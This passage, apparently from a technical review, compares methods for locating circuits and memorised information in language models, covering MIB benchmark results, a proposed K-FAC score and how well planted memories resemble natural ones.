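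These averages mostly reflect large circuits. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections get half of the weight, while those with less than 1% get only about 1%. Suppose f is 0 for every circuit with up to half of the connections and 1 for the full model. The area under the straight line between those two points is 0.25, so the performance ratio is 0.25 and the distance is 0.75. Random rankings get about the same scores in GPT-2 small. Researchers who want a small circuit therefore need to see the whole curve as well as the combined score.

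The table shows the distance for four combinations of task and model (lower is better) and the AUC on the network with a known circuit (higher is better).

| Method | AUC, known circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
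| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

*MIB* finds that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method overall, although the other attribution patching methods and the learned mask are competitive. The ranking also varies by task. On the challenging science questions, plain EAP had the lowest distance of any method.

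Exact patching was the best method for GPT-2 small but much worse than its approximations for Qwen. *MIB* suggests that it did worse on Qwen partly because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of patching many at once. However, the learned mask considers connections together, and it did not come first either.

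On the network with a known circuit, exact patching had an AUC of 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Having too few examples cannot fully explain this, because the added noise would pull the AUC towards 0.5. Exact patching must have systematically ranked connections outside the circuit above those inside it. This is a reason for caution about using exact patching as the standard for judging faster methods. But the result comes from only one network, and the random ranking's score of 0.44 suggests that small differences in this column are not meaningful.

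The information flow routes method ignores the effects of interventions and keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. It scored poorly on ordinary models, and was sometimes worse than random on Llama, but it matched EAP-IG with blended inputs on the known circuit. The distance scores may favour methods based on patching because the benchmark uses patching to evaluate circuits. In ordinary models, rankings made with activations from matched prompts beat rankings made with average activations. *MIB* describes this as expected because the evaluation also uses matched prompts. On the known circuit, EAP did slightly better with average activations (0.78 compared with 0.73).

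A second track tests methods for locating where a model represents a specific concept, such as the carried digit in an addition. The best methods learn a direction in the activations from examples of the concept. Features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many parts without a target concept, did no better than ordinary neurons.

*MIB* has a public leaderboard and evaluates submitted methods on private test data. In a 2025 shared task built on the benchmark, teams improved the circuit scores by combining the rankings from several methods.

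### The missing test of Fisher information and K-FAC

LACUNA, *MIB* and the two tests by Chang and colleagues do not include a Fisher or K-FAC score. Mayner's experiment did test K-FAC, but for grouping pieces of weight matrices, not for locating a behaviour.

The closest thing to a K-FAC score in these tests is the Activations method. Setting a neuron to zero removes the contribution of its output weights, v. If a is the neuron's activation and G is the gradient covariance from K-FAC, the predicted KL divergence is

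½ · E[a²] · vᵀGv

If the predictions are equally sensitive to every direction in the MLP block's output, vᵀGv is proportional to the squared length of v, and K-FAC ranks the neurons in a layer by the root mean square of a times the length of v. The Activations method uses almost the same score, but with the average absolute value of a. With 0.1% of neurons planted, Activations found between 7.5% and 34% of them, depending on the model, and it was the weakest of the five methods at deleting memorised passages. A real K-FAC score might do better because G measures how much each direction of the output matters to the predictions.

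LACUNA would be a good test of diagonal Fisher information, which also gives one score per weight. A researcher could compute the score on questions about the people to be forgotten, divide it by the same score for the people to be kept, and compare the result with the true mask. This would test the ranking directly, without an unlearning step. LACUNA suits K-FAC less well because each K-FAC direction usually combines weights inside and outside the mask. The planted neurons of Chang and colleagues would be a better test for K-FAC, since a neuron's output weights form a whole column of a matrix.

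### How closely planted locations resemble natural ones

Planting forces a network to store information in less space than it would normally use. The LACUNA models memorised clearly fewer details than models that could use all their weights, and those limited to 1% or 2% of the eligible weights memorised too little for a test. A network also may not use all the space it is given. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their chosen neurons may contribute nothing to the planted sentence, so a method may score lower for correctly ignoring them. They suspect this was less common when they planted sentences in fewer neurons, where every method found a larger share of the chosen neurons.

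Experimenters also choose the planted location at random, whereas ordinary training may favour certain layers or kinds of component. A method that exploits this preference gains no advantage when the location is random. Planting could also leave marks that make the weights easier to find than natural ones. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier to recognise the masked weights, and it did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485 compared with 0.438).

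The mask methods performed best in both tests by Chang and colleagues, which is the best evidence that results on planted text carry over to natural memories. This evidence covers passages recited almost word for word and considers only MLP neurons, so it may not extend to skills or attention heads. It is also not fully independent, because the mask methods learn by suppressing neurons and the deletion test evaluates them also by suppressing neurons.

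Boglioni and colleagues accept that an ordinary model may not store a memory in any small set of weights. If so, a method could do well on planted locations but have nothing comparable to find in an ordinary model. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorises to chosen weights during training, so that developers know where to look.
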